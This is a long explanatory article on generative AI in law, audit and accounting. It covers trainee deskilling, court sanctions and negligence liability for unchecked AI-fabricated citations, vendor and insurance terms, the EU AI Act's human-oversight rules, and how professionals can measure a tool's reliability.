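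The Institute of Chartered Accountants of Scotland (ICAS) commissioned a year-long study of one mid-sized British firm, Beever and Struthers, with 50 interviews and surveys of more than 200 accounting professionals. ICAS (2026) reports that 72% feared generative AI could make errors or reach wrong decisions. That figure measures concern about the tool, and none of the headline figures measures the accountants' skill. In *Generative AI and Professional Judgement*, a case study of a British mid-tier practice, Chai, Nicholson and colleagues found that accountants used AI as a "sparring partner" for structured, less risky tasks and kept the complex ones for people. They list deskilling and "never skilling" as possible effects, and also worry that accountants will ask AI for feedback they used to get from each other.

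In a survey by Caseware, which sells audit software, 88% of auditors saw at least some risk to professional judgement, according to Accounting Today's *Auditors worry AI undermines professional judgment, trust*. People in these surveys may well be right, but senior professionals could have said much the same about juniors before AI. Without the same survey from 2019, it is hard to know how much of the concern is new.

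### Was the old training any good?

Some lawyers think the profession is sentimental about junior work. Alessandro Galtieri, deputy general counsel at the telecoms company Colt, told LexisNexis that drafting and marking up contracts "is often just drudgery". Tony Randle of the law firm Shoosmiths expects AI to make juniors proficient faster by replacing repetitive groundwork with reasoning and explanation.

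AI can probably take over some of the drudgery without much harm to a trainee's judgement. A trainee who reads 400 leases probably learns most of what he will learn from the first 30, so he loses little if AI reads the other 370. But when trainees read all 400, the client's fee also covered their training. Once a tool can read them all, someone has to decide that the trainee will still read 30, and someone has to pay for his time. The firm may hesitate to do so, since he could take what he learns to a competitor.

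Some skills will also stop mattering. Jagdip Panesar of Clifford Chance, another law firm, notes that computer-aided design for architects and MRI scans for doctors raised similar fears, and says that in practice they expanded opportunities to learn. Few auditors today need to add up long columns by hand, but they still need to understand why rising sales are suspicious at a company that is losing staff and floor space. Professionals can safely lose a skill if nobody needs it to review the tool's output, but reviewers do need to be able to find faults.

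### How to tell whether reviewers are getting worse

The most direct test would be to give successive groups of second-year associates the same memos, with planted errors and omissions, and see whether later groups catch fewer. A firm's ordinary catch rate would not be a reliable measure, because it can fall when the tool improves. The firm would also have to keep the memos secret and the law in them fixed.

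Comparing year groups would still mix the effects of AI with those of other changes, such as changes in recruitment and remote work. A large firm could better isolate AI's effect by randomly assigning some trainees to do their first six months of research and drafting without AI, others to use an assistant that only explains and gives hints, and the rest to use the normal tools. It would then test them all at one, three and five years. Trainees working without AI might complain, particularly if they had to stay later.

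The tests should include work without AI as well as review of AI drafts. Suppose an AI draft omits a tax relief and the associate reviewing it doesn't notice. If he finds the relief when he researches the question himself, he has the knowledge but the draft misled him. If he misses it both times, he may never have learned the rule, and the firm should compare him with trainees who learned without AI. If he finds it only when offered a bonus, the problem is probably effort.

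A serious decline in professional judgement would eventually show up in audit inspections and negligence claims, but slowly. Most trainees who started when ChatGPT was new are still some years from signing anything important.

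## Who answers in law and discipline when AI-assisted work is wrong?

In law, audit and accounting, whoever signs the work answers for it, whatever produced it. If a trainee copies a wrong filing date from an AI tool into a memo and the tax adviser signs it without noticing, the client will hold the adviser and her firm to account, and her professional body may do the same. Hill Dickinson's *Professional negligence* (2026), a law firm's article, finds this position in three British publications from the Law Society, the Civil Justice Council and the surveyors' professional body, all of which appeared or took effect in the first half of 2026.

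A judge can fine a lawyer for breaking the court's rules even if no client lost money, and a professional body can discipline a member for careless work. But a client who wants compensation generally has to prove that the carelessness caused a loss.

### What a lawyer's signature certifies

Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a document filed in an American federal civil case certifies that existing law, or a serious argument for changing it, supports her legal claims. She certifies this to the best of her knowledge, "formed after an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", and an invented case does not count as existing law. The judge applies an objective test, whether a reasonable lawyer would have filed the document, so good intentions are no defence.

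The duty is also non-delegable, meaning it stays with the lawyer even when someone or something else does the work. She may ask a paralegal to check her citations, but she has still broken the rule if the paralegal misses a fake. In *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al*, Will (2026) applied Delaware's similar rule and wrote that a lawyer cannot meet the duty "by relying on a paralegal, much less on an artificial intelligence program".

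Paying for a specialist tool does not change this. In *Milton Robinson Teletor Cojom v. Roblen, LLC* (2025), the US District Court for the District of Connecticut fined a lawyer $500 over fabricated citations that came from Descrybe.AI, a legal research tool. Mealey's *Lawyer Hit With $4,000 Sanction For AI’s Fake Cites* (2026) reports a larger fine in Pennsylvania for eight fake citations from one of the "most premier and frequently utilized legal research tools".

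### When a judge must find bad faith

An opponent who wants sanctions under Rule 11 must normally show the lawyer the motion first and give her 21 days to withdraw the challenged filing. The lawyer gets no such chance when a judge raises sanctions without a motion, so some appeal courts require the judge to find more than carelessness before imposing them.

When a judge raises Rule 11 sanctions on her own initiative, the federal appeals court for New York requires bad faith, and the one for California and other western states ordinarily requires conduct close to contempt of court. But in *Lexos Media IP, LLC v. Overstock.com, Inc* (2026), the federal district court in Kansas applied the ordinary objective test even though the judge had raised the matter herself. In such cases, the same careless citation could therefore bring a Rule 11 fine in Kansas but not in New York, although the New York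 judge could still refer the lawyer to a disciplinary committee.

Bad faith covers more than lying. Greenberg Traurig explains that Judge Failla found Steven Feldman had acted in bad faith because he either knew that existing law did not support his citations or consciously avoided finding out. On that reasoning, refusing to check can be bad faith, but misunderstanding a case after reading them all is not.

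Judges also have an inherent power to punish misconduct, and a federal statute lets them make lawyers pay for needlessly prolonging a case. The National Law Review describes a New York lawsuit in which sanctions under either one required clear evidence that the claims were baseless and brought in bad faith. The judge inferred bad faith partly from filings full of invented legal authority and leftover AI prompts, and awarded $85,056 in fees and costs.

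### How courts divide the fault

Five lawyers signed the two briefs in *Lexos*. The briefs contained invented quotations, cited a nonexistent case and misdescribed other cases. The judge found that all five lawyers had violated Rule 11, then set each lawyer's sanction according to their share of the fault.

| Lawyer | Part in the briefs | Sanction |
|---|---|---|
| Co-counsel with 30 years' experience | Used ChatGPT, did not check the results and did not tell the others | $5,000, loss of permission to appear in the court, and an order to report himself to his state regulators |
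| Lead lawyer, who managed his firm | Read neither brief | $3,000 and an order to introduce checking procedures at the firm |
| Senior lawyer at the same firm | Read neither brief | $3,000 |
| Local counsel | Read both on the day they were due but did not check the citations | $1,000 |
| Associate | Drafted other sections and made small edits | None beyond the finding |

The co-counsel asked the judge to punish only him, but she refused because each lawyer who signed had a separate duty. She spared the associate because his seniors had put him in an "untenable position". They had asked him for minor edits, and he would have had to second-guess a lawyer with decades more experience. The two men who had read neither brief pointed out that their firm banned AI. The judge replied that a ban without training, enforcement or checking did not assure her that the problem would not recur, particularly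 when the firm worked with outside lawyers the ban did not cover.

Courts expect local counsel to vouch for the visiting lawyers they sponsor. In one case before the US District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania, the local lawyer swore to remain responsible for the visitor's conduct and filings. This can be awkward, since the visitor usually writes the brief and may send it a few hours before the deadline.

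Keckley (2026) reports that in November 2026 a federal magistrate judge in Delaware found that three lawyers had broken the rules of professional conduct over a brief containing authorities that AI had invented. The judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two of them. The third, the local counsel, had said that he received the brief at the last minute, but he took responsibility for its errors.

The late delivery probably helped him, but it cannot be a general excuse. The local counsel in *Lexos* had to pay $1,000 even though he too received the drafts on the day they were due, and he apologised. According to Data Privacy + Security Insider's *Judge Issues Public Admonition, $12,000 Sanctions for Hallucinations* (2026), he had also volunteered not to sponsor visiting lawyers for a year.

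Both judges kept the question of whether each lawyer had broken a rule separate from the question of his penalty. Taking responsibility did not undo the violation, though it may have reduced the penalty. If judges reward it too generously, a local lawyer will have less reason to check a late brief, because he can apologise if somebody finds a mistake. He could also ask for more time or refuse to sign.

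### Can a firm avoid punishment?

In *Leiske*, decided three days after Keckley's report, Delaware's Court of Chancery fined a partner at the firm Richards, Layton & Finger $2,500 but did not sanction the firm, according to *Richards Layton Atty Fined For AI Gaffe, Firm Not Sanctioned* (Krebs, 2026). The court's rule makes a firm jointly responsible for its lawyers' violations unless the circumstances are exceptional.

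The Legal 500's *Law Firm Escapes Sanctions By Having Clear Policy For Use Of AI* (2026) describes how a firm avoided sanctions over a partner's AI-assisted brief. The firm had barred unapproved tools since March 2023 and required an experienced lawyer to review AI output since July 2025, and more than 200 employees had completed its training. The partner, who chaired the firm's AI subcommittee, wrote the brief with the help of a tool he was piloting, which the firm had not approved for general use. He left the citations to a junior lawyer and a paralegal, and signed the brief. The court concluded that the firm "did the right thing" and that he had bypassed its controls.

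A good policy can therefore protect the firm even when it does not protect the signer. The firm in *Lexos* had a policy, but it was a bare prohibition, and nobody with authority read the briefs. The Delaware firm avoided only punishment by the court. If the partner's carelessness had lost a client money, the firm's training records would not normally have saved it from paying compensation.

Supervisors have their own duties. In *Hill v. Workday* (2026), the US District Court for the Northern District of California said that a supervising lawyer should at least read and understand every pleading and check that its citations are accurate. A partner who supervises ten busy associates may find that hard.

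### The audit partner and the accountant

International auditing standards put similar duties on the engagement partner. The partner may assign work to others, but keeps overall responsibility for the quality of the audit and must be involved enough to judge whether the conclusions are sound. ISA 220, the standard on audit quality, lists automation bias among the things that can impair an auditor's scepticism.

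In the United Kingdom, the partner signs the audit report in her own name on behalf of the firm. Under the Companies Act, being named creates no extra civil liability for her, so a company that sues over a bad audit will usually sue the firm. The regulator can discipline both the firm and the partner, so by signing she risks her career more than her own money.

The accountants' code of ethics covers tax and advisory work as well as audit. ACCA's *Key areas of risk when adopting AI*, written by lawyers for the international accountancy body, says that members can neither "abdicate nor outsource" their responsibility for scepticism and judgement to technology. An accountant who breaks the code can be disciplined even if no client sues. A management consultant who belongs to no professional body has no equivalent code, so his client depends mainly on the contract and the general law.

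KPMG's British firm has tried a kind of audit that would make these duties harder to fulfil. The Irish Times reported in November 2026 that the firm had used more than 100 AI agents to audit a company in the FTSE 250, an index of medium-sized listed companies, while a conventional team audited the same accounts. The agents gathered and analysed data, documented the work, suggested next steps and drafted conclusions. Staff set the agents' objectives, supplied information about the business, checked the work periodically and challenged the conclusions.

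An audit partner then signed off the experimental audit, but KPMG did not rely on that audit when it signed the company's real accounts, so no investor could have lost money by trusting the partner's sign-off. The sign-off also doesn't show whether a partner would be willing to sign if the agents' work were the only audit.

KPMG said the agents sometimes went deeper than its accountants and asked better questions. But the firm hopes to sell the product, and its claims are hard to assess without a count of the errors each audit missed. A person had to step in when one agent failed to match a set of regulations to the company's documents. Cath Burnet, KPMG's UK head of audit, said the technology was not yet available at the scale needed for thousands of audits and that few companies had clean enough data. KPMG plans to expand the project to up to 20 larger audits.

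Burnet also said that the system gives "full traceability", because it records each agent's use of documents down to single characters and timestamps. Such a log would let the partner trace a figure to its source, which the tax adviser cannot do with her memo. It would be less useful for finding a contract that no agent opened, and a partner could not read all the logs of 100 agents.

The Financial Reporting Council, which received an overview of the experiment, has not relaxed its position. "Whatever technology a firm uses, the auditor remains accountable," said Mark Babington, its executive director of regulatory standards. He added that auditors must be able to explain how they used the technology, challenge its output and stand behind the evidence.

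The council is also worried about what firms do with the agents' findings. UK rules limit the advice auditors can sell to the companies they audit, because they might have to audit the results of that advice. Hodge (2026) reports in *UK regulator warns audit firms over independence risks of hyping AI insights* that the council told firms not to overhype their AI to sell extra services. If an agent finds a way for the company to save money and the firm offers to help, the partner's independence may suffer even if the finding is correct.

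### When is a professional negligent?

A client who wants compensation in England usually claims negligence. He must show that the adviser owed him a duty of care, that she fell below the standard of a competent practitioner and that this caused his loss. The duty is rarely in dispute, because he hired her, and most arguments are about the standard.

The classic test of professional negligence comes from *Bolam*, a 1957 case about a patient who suffered fractures during electroconvulsive therapy. His doctors had not given him a drug to relax his muscles, and medical opinion was divided on whether they should have. The judge told the jury that a doctor is not negligent if he follows a practice that a responsible body of doctors accepts as proper, even if other doctors disagree. Courts have applied the test to other professions. In *Bolitho* (1997), the House of Lords added that a judge may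 reject the experts' opinion if it does not withstand logical analysis.

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* (July 2026), written by a group of senior lawyers, sets out how such principles apply to AI. It concludes that existing law can resolve most disputes about AI. Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* notes that the taskforce's statement is not law, although English judges have adopted its earlier ones on cryptoassets and smart contracts. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), which considers medical claims, summarises one conclusion as "Bolam still applies".

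Suppose the tax adviser signs her memo without checking the filing date, even though the check would take two minutes and professional bodies tell their members to verify AI output. She would struggle to find responsible tax advisers willing to tell a court that skipping the check was proper.

She might reply that nobody checks dates any more because the tools are so reliable. Solicitors in Hong Kong tried a similar defence in *Edward Wong Finance v Johnson Stokes & Master*, decided in 1983. They had followed the local custom of handing over the purchase money in exchange for the other solicitor's promise to send the documents, and he disappeared with the money. The Privy Council held that they were negligent even though the custom was general, because the risk was foreseeable and they could easily have avoided it. A court could likewise find it negligent not to check the statute, even if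 the whole profession had stopped doing so.

If the memo omits an obscure relief, the client has a weaker claim. He must show that a competent adviser taking proper care would have found it. If such an adviser would probably have missed it too, the adviser who signed the memo is not negligent, and the client bears the loss. By signing, she took responsibility for the whole memo but did not guarantee that it was right.

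Perrault, a tax disputes lawyer, expects future claims to concern errors of this subtler kind, such as a clause that reads well but weakens the client's position. She thinks courts may ask whether a reasonably competent solicitor using such tools would have spotted the problem. An experiment with errors planted in a memo would be useful evidence. A defendant who missed an error would have a weaker defence if 90 of 100 competent lawyers caught it than if only 10 did, though in the second case a judge could still decide that the other 90 should have done better.

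No court appears to have ruled in a client's negligence claim that relying on unchecked AI output fell below the professional standard. 4 Pump Court's *The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) says few cases on AI liability have reached the courts. The decisions about fake citations concern a lawyer's duty to the court. *Cork v Smith*, a 2026 High Court case that Perrault describes, also concerns that duty. In that case, AI-assisted material reached the judge without adequate checks, and the firm reported itself to its regulator.

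Those decisions would probably help a client prove carelessness, but the client would still need to prove a loss. Feldman's client, Affable Avenue, lost its case by default because of his conduct. To recover much from him, it would normally have to show that it would have done better with a careful lawyer.

### Could it be negligent not to use AI?

The taskforce also thinks that a professional could be negligent for failing to use AI. It says, in a passage quoted in Legal Futures' *Lawyers “could be negligent” for failing to use AI*, that a court would ask whether a reasonable professional of comparable rank and specialism "should have used AI in that context". The answer would depend on professional guidance and on expert evidence about what competent people in the field do. The law firm DAC Beachcroft points out that the idea is not new, but no court appears to have decided this point either.

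The American tugboat case *The T.J. Hooper* (1932) shows how it might happen. Two tugs lost their barges in a storm that they could have avoided if they had carried working radios and heard the weather forecast. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand held these owners liable, reasoning that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a useful device.

English law gives more protection to people who avoid new tools. Under *Bolam*, an adviser who researches by hand is not negligent for doing so if a responsible body of advisers still does the same and can defend the practice logically. That defence will weaken if AI tools become clearly better at a particular task and their work is easy to check. This seems likely to happen sooner for sorting 100,000 emails in a lawsuit than for tax advice, because lawyers can measure what share of the relevant emails a tool finds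 and compare it with a person's.

The client would also have to prove that a tool would have made a difference. A tool's output may include the missing relief on one day and omit it on another, and by trial the vendor may have withdrawn the version that the adviser could have used. This would make many claims hard to win even after a court accepts the principle.

Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* describes lawyers as having to avoid both sanctions for using AI carelessly and negligence claims for refusing to use it. The risk of sanctions is much greater at present, since judges fine lawyers for careless use almost every week and the negligence claims are still a prediction. Perrault thinks that responsible use of AI may become part of competent practice.

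### When an AI tool replaces a junior

If a trainee carelessly gets a date wrong in a memo, his firm must normally compensate the client, because an employer is vicariously liable for wrongs that employees commit in their work. This applies even if the adviser who reviewed the memo took proper care.

If an AI tool makes the same mistake, no employee has been careless with the date. DAC Beachcroft notes that AI has no legal personality and cannot itself be liable, so the firm cannot be vicariously liable for the tool's mistake. The client must instead show that a person was careless, such as the adviser who did not check the date or the partner who bought an unsuitable tool. He will often succeed. But if the adviser reviewed the memo properly and the firm chose the tool with care, the client may recover nothing, although he would have been compensated if a trainee had made the mistake.

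Non-delegable duties may close part of this gap. In English negligence law, an organisation with such a duty remains liable if someone it engaged to do the work is careless, even an outside contractor. Clyde & Co says NHS trusts will owe patients this kind of duty when they use AI. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) reports that the taskforce expanded its analysis of these duties in the final statement. *New tech, old law part 2* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026) lists them among the main changes for businesses that supply or use AI.

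It is less clear how far this would help the adviser's client. Her firm promised him reasonable care and cannot transfer that obligation to a software company. But such a promise usually doesn't guarantee a correct answer, and a court would still have to decide what counts as careless work when a machine did it.

English rules on who may conduct litigation raise a related problem. Datoo, a member of the Law Society's council, explains that the Court of Appeal in *Mazur* allowed unauthorised staff to carry out litigation tasks for an authorised lawyer, provided the lawyer keeps responsibility for the tasks and arranges proper direction, supervision and control. Datoo asks what happens if an AI system chooses the next step, drafts the document and files it after a nominal review. The authorised lawyer's name would be on the file, but it is doubtful that she would still be conducting the litigation.

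### Software vendors

If an advisory firm pays a client for a mistake that began with its AI tool, it may want to recover the money from the vendor. Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms* says a contract between the AI provider and the user will often settle who bears the risk.

Standard terms generally favour the vendor. OpenAI, for example, has for some years told individual users in its terms to evaluate output for accuracy and not to treat it as a substitute for professional advice. It has also capped its liability at the greater of $100 and the fees paid in the previous 12 months. Large firms can negotiate better terms, but they rarely publish them.

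In a hypothetical example, a firm pays $12,000 a year for a tool under a contract that caps the vendor's liability at one year's fees. The tool gives ten clients the same wrong filing date, and each loses $20,000. The firm could owe its clients $200,000 and recover at most $12,000 from the vendor. Perrault warns that AI can quickly spread one mistake across many matters, so a cap that looks adequate for one client may not cover ten.

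A firm or client that has no contract with the developer could try to sue it in negligence. Legal IT Insider reports the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's view that developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for unforeseeable downstream harm. A wrong date in a tax memo is easy to foresee, but the developer can answer that it told users to check. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement* adds that when software develops its own way of working, even its makers may not understand how it works. A court may then find it hard to decide whether they took reasonable care.

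The firm could also try to pass some of the risk to its client. ACCA's article suggests explaining in the engagement letter how far the firm relies on AI, and considering a disclaimer. Disclosure gives the client a chance to object. A disclaimer is more doubtful, because the client is paying for the adviser's judgement and professional rules often restrict how far advisers can limit their liability. American lawyers, for instance, generally may not limit malpractice liability in advance unless a separate lawyer advises the client.

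### Insurers

Professional indemnity insurance pays when a client sues over negligent advice. Many policies don't mention AI, but one that covers negligent advice in general will usually cover a bad memo whether the adviser or a tool wrote the first draft.

Some American insurers have started to exclude AI-related claims. W. R. Berkley drew up an "absolute" exclusion for several kinds of policy, including professional liability, that removes cover for almost any claim arising from the use of AI. An adviser who accepted that wording could be uninsured against a claim over a memo if an AI tool had contributed one wrong sentence. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for the industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. They apply to general liability policies, which mostly cover injury and damage, so they matter less for professional advice.

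Solicitors in England have better protection. Their regulator sets minimum terms for their insurance and permits only a short list of exclusions, and AI has not traditionally been on that list. The insurer can still raise the premium, and it will want to know how the firm uses AI. Many firms could not answer accurately, because some of their staff use AI tools that the firm has not approved.

Indemnity insurance policies also commonly exclude fines. In *Leiske*, the court required the partner to pay his fine personally.

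### Laws that require human oversight

The European Union's AI Act goes further than these rules by requiring human oversight before anything goes wrong. Under Article 14, providers of "high-risk" AI systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, decide not to use the system and stop it. Organisations that use such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

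Article 14 also names automation bias and requires the provider to enable the person overseeing the system to remain aware of it. But awareness may not achieve much. The Wharton participants often followed wrong answers even when they got immediate feedback. Competent people with enough time and the authority to say no would probably make more difference.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them until December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, and until August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

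The list covers little professional advice. It includes systems that help judges to research and interpret the facts and the law, and similar systems in alternative dispute resolution. A lawyer who sits as an arbitrator might use a high-risk system to help her decide a dispute and an unlisted one to research a client's brief. Consultants may be covered if they run a recruitment system for a client, since the list includes hiring. It does not include ordinary audit tests, strategy reports or tax memos, so Article 14 will not apply to the tax adviser's tool even when the postponement ends.

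## How much must a professional understand about the tool?

From December 2027, Article 14 of the EU AI Act will require the people who oversee high-risk AI systems to understand those systems' limits. American lawyers already have a similar duty for any AI tool they use. But a professional can understand a tool in several ways. A tax adviser who uses AI to draft a client memo could know how the system works internally, how often it fails on similar memos, or why it wrote what it did about this client. Knowing tax law well enough to write the memo herself may matter more than understanding the tool.

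### Four kinds of understanding

A generative assistant produces text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next, using patterns from its training. An adviser who understands this knows that the tool can invent a case, and roughly where to expect trouble. Solicitors Journal's *Why AI governance for lawyers needs judgement, not rules* gives recent court decisions as an example. Few people have written about them yet, so a model relying on its training will do badly, though it can summarise one decently if the lawyer supplies the text. It will usually do better on an important ruling that bloggers have discussed for ten years.

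This rule of thumb is useful but crude. Many tools now search for sources before they answer, and ten years of blog posts may describe a rule that has since changed. More technical knowledge would add little, because even an engineer who helped build the model could not tell from its billions of internal numbers whether the filing date in the adviser's memo is right.

Knowing how often the tool fails would help her more. If it gets one filing date in 1,000 wrong but misdescribes one court decision in 20, she should spend her time checking the decisions, whatever the cause of the errors. Doctors prescribed paracetamol for decades while researchers disagreed about how it relieves pain, because the doctors had good evidence of its effects on patients. But if the memo describes 15 court decisions, she would know only that there is a 54% chance that at least one is misdescribed (1 − 0.95¹⁵), but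 not which ones.

Knowing why a tool produced an output matters most with scoring models. An auditor who learns that an estimate of bad debts rests mainly on payment records from a boom year can challenge the estimate without recalculating it. The tax adviser has less need to know why her tool cited one case rather than another, because she can read the case and see whether it supports the memo. But the reason might help her correct an omission, such as a relief that the tool ruled out because it used the wrong turnover figure for the client.

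Solicitors Journal's *The illusion of competence in the age of AI* describes a junior lawyer who used AI to write a note on whether a claim had been brought too late, without engaging with the subject himself. The note was clear and confident, but it relied on cases with different facts. Knowing more about language models would not have helped him, but in the article's view he would probably have noticed the problem if he had read the cases.

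Of the four, only knowledge of the subject could be enough on its own. If the adviser knew the subject and had unlimited time, she could check all 40 claims and research what was missing, and it would hardly matter how the tool worked or how often it failed. She needs to understand the tool mainly because she doesn't want to check everything. Williams makes the related point that a lawyer, unlike an airline pilot, can examine the output before relying on it.

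### What the rules require

In July 2024 the American Bar Association, the main national association of lawyers, issued Formal Opinion 512 on generative AI. The opinion is advisory, but state regulators often follow the association's lead. Under the opinion, lawyers need a "reasonable understanding" of the tool's capabilities and limitations, but they need not become experts in the technology. They may draw on other people's expertise to get that understanding. They must also verify the output, to a degree that depends on the tool and the task. A lawyer may check less when her experience with a tool gives her a "reasonable basis for relying on its results".

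The opinion gives the example of a lawyer who wants a tool to summarise many long contracts. She may first test it on a smaller set by reading those contracts herself and comparing them with the summaries. If the summaries are accurate, she does not necessarily have to read all the rest. Evidence of how often the tool fails can therefore replace some of the reading, but the opinion sets no minimum number of contracts to test.

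National Law Review's *From Human-in-the-Loop to Human-at-the-Helm* (2026) attributes to the opinion the much stricter view that a lawyer who cannot explain how a tool reached its output cannot meaningfully supervise it. Under that standard, nobody could supervise a generative assistant, because even its developers often can't explain how it reached its output. The article also gives a more workable version, that the lawyer must understand the reasoning behind the output well enough to identify when it is wrong, which mostly requires knowledge of law.

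The *Administrative Order of the Chief Administrative Judge of the Courts* (New York State Unified Court System, 2026) added Part 161 to the state's court rules, effective 1 June 2026. Under the model rule that Part 161 allows judges to adopt, anyone who uses an AI tool to prepare a court paper is expected to "understand that tool's capabilities and limitations". But signers certify that they have reviewed the paper and that it contains no fabricated material, not that they understand the tool, and the warning about sanctions also applies to the review. A lawyer who reads every case she cites would therefore have little to fear from the rule even if she knew nothing about her tool, but an expert on language models might face sanctions for missing an invented case. The same expectations apply to people who represent themselves, many of whom can neither assess the tool nor check the law.

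The New York State Bar Association approved its own guidance, *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers’ Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), on 31 October. The guidance has separate guidelines on competence, verification and agents that lawyers authorise to act. *Guidelines on artificial intelligence issued for lawyers* (Katz, 2026) says that one of the association's aims is to keep humans in charge of legal decisions.

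Williams analysed a version from earlier in the year. He reports that the committee reviewed the research, accepted that independent benchmarks were not available and questioned whether "supervision-without-understanding" can work. It still told lawyers to vet tools for "reliability, accuracy, and security". A lawyer can investigate security by reading the contract and asking the vendor where it stores her data, but she has almost nothing to consult about a tool's reliability on tax memos.

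California's bar has chosen a simpler requirement. Mondaq's *California State Bar Issues 2026 Ethics Guidance On AI Use* explains that the lawyer responsible for a court paper should personally read and verify every citation in it. She has to understand the case rather than the tool, and she can easily tell whether she has complied. But the checking takes up some of the time the tool might have saved, and she can't learn from the cited cases which ones the tool left out.

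### Three duties and three measurements

Williams, who works at a New York appeals court, examined the rules, opinions, reports and training materials that guide the state's lawyers and judges. He found three duties in them and matched each with an idea from research on automation.

| Duty | Idea from research | What the adviser would have to know or decide |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the tool's "capabilities and limitations" | Calibration | Whether her confidence in the tool matches how well it writes tax memos |
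| Verify in proportion to the tool and the task | Task-specific trust (the technical term is "functional specificity") | Whether it is better at filing dates than at court decisions, and by how much |
| "Carefully review" the work before filing | The decision to rely | Whether to keep, correct or delete each claim |

She can often make the last decision by opening the statute. For the other two duties, she needs information she can't get from the memo.

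Williams takes his three measurements, the frequency, severity and detectability of failures, from engineers who study how machines fail. A published error rate measures only frequency. Suppose one tool gets 2% of claims wrong, always by inventing a case, and its users catch 95% of these errors. Another gets 1% wrong, always by misreading a real case, and its users catch 40%. The first leaves errors in 0.1% of claims (0.02 × 0.05) and the second in 0.6% (0.01 × 0.60), so a firm that chose the tool with the lower error rate would let through six times as many errors. That could still be the better choice if an invented case does more than six times as much damage as a misread one.

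How much of this information a lawyer needs depends on which of Williams's five options she chooses when checking is expensive. She needs to know nothing about the tool if she declines the work or writes the memo without it, and very little if she checks everything, which includes redoing the research. If she uses the tool only for parts that it does well and that she can check, such as filing dates, she needs its error rate on those parts.

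The professional's remaining option is to check some claims and accept the risk on the others. This is probably the most common way to use these tools, and it requires the most evidence. She needs to know how often each kind of error occurs, how much it would harm the client and how many errors she usually misses. Williams thinks the duties permit this option, though it may expose the professional to liability.

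### Procedure in place of evidence

Williams argues that institutions prescribe procedures when they can't find evidence about reliability. They write policies, require training, run pilot projects, recommend specialists and tell somebody to review the output. He calls this a category error, because a procedure can establish that a review took place but not that it was likely to find the mistakes. New York's court system, for example, approves AI tools for its own staff, but approval means a tool is technologically safe to use, not that it suits a particular task. A bar association report advises legal aid organisations to measure their own error rates, although they have little money and nobody has given them a method.

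English lawyers have a similar problem. Legal Futures' *Competence in an AI world* (2026) says that neither the solicitors' regulator nor the barristers' regulator has provided a practical way to assess whether a lawyer is overseeing AI-assisted work effectively.

One of Williams's examples, *Withers*, does not support him very well. He objects that the firm's policy did not specify how much verification the tool and task needed. But the city's lead lawyer had not checked the cases at all, so knowing precise error rates would not have helped her, though a better procedure might have.

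Procedure can also leave useful records. Williams mentions a New York judge, Gerald Lebovits, who concludes in the New York State Bar Association's *AI and the Courts* that courts currently have only "process evidence" about AI-assisted work, such as draft histories and prompt logs. If these records showed that a lawyer had a 30-page brief open for two minutes before signing it, a judge could reasonably conclude that the lawyer had not reviewed it. The records would be much less useful for deciding whether three hours of review had been enough.

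Williams also thinks that the specialist expertise lawyers are supposed to draw on does not exist. That is too strong, because a colleague who has checked a hundred of the tool's tax memos is worth asking about how well it performs, even if she could not defend her judgement as a scientific measurement.

### What existing tests can show

There is a little research on generative tools in law. LegalBench is a public benchmark of 162 tasks that test kinds of legal reasoning, such as spotting the issue in a dispute. A high score shows that a model can recognise a type of contract clause, but not how often its memos leave one out. *Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl and colleagues, 2024) found that general-purpose models answered 58–82% of questions about case law incorrectly, but much better models have since replaced the ones it tested. Salinas and colleagues asked law professors to compare AI answers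 about contract law with answers from other professors. The professors generally preferred the AI answers, but they were judging which answer would be better for students and had no fixed standard of correctness.

Liu and colleagues' citation benchmark comes closer to measuring how easily errors can be caught, but it used AI systems as the checkers. Williams is right that none of these studies measured how often practising lawyers catch each kind of error in an AI draft, and this is probably the most important gap in the research.

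His one exception is document review software, whose recall lawyers can measure. Courts have accepted it for more than a decade, partly because people can establish the right answers for a sample at reasonable cost, and partly because the legal standard is a rate, so finding 80% of the relevant documents may be good enough. A tax memo is different, because one wrong date can lead to a penalty for the client even if the other 39 claims are correct.

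Vendors could run the missing tests, but they have an interest in the results, and even independent testers may depend on their cooperation. In February 2025, Vals AI, a company that tests AI models, published a comparison of several legal products with human lawyers. Vendors volunteered for it, chose which tasks to enter and could withdraw before publication, as LexisNexis did. Such a comparison is more informative than an advertisement, but a buyer can't assume that a product missing from the results would have done as well as those included.

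That leaves the firm's own trials, which Williams criticises as small, unrecorded and unshared, though they don't have to be. If advisers check 300 claims and find no errors, they can be about 95% confident that the tool gets fewer than 1% of such claims wrong, because a tool with a 1% error rate would get all 300 right only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). At 40 claims per memo, this takes eight memos. Reaching the same confidence about court decisions alone, at 15 per memo, takes 20 memos. A firm with 50 tax advisers could collect that many in a week or two if the advisers recorded which claims they checked and what they found.

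A trial like this has weaknesses even when the firm keeps good records. An error that the adviser misses is recorded as a correct claim, and an omission isn't recorded. The trial also has to resemble the later work. A lawyer who has tested a tool on short documents has learned little about how it handles a 500-page file or another state's law.

Some tests used in practice are much more improvised. Williams cites *Matter of Weber*, a 2024 dispute about a trust in which an expert witness had used Microsoft's Copilot to check his calculation of damages. The witness could not remember his prompt, identify Copilot's sources or explain how it worked. The judge put the same investment question to Copilot on three court computers and received three slightly different answers, all between about $948,000 and $951,000. This was good evidence that the tool was inconsistent, but identical answers would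 not have shown that it was accurate.

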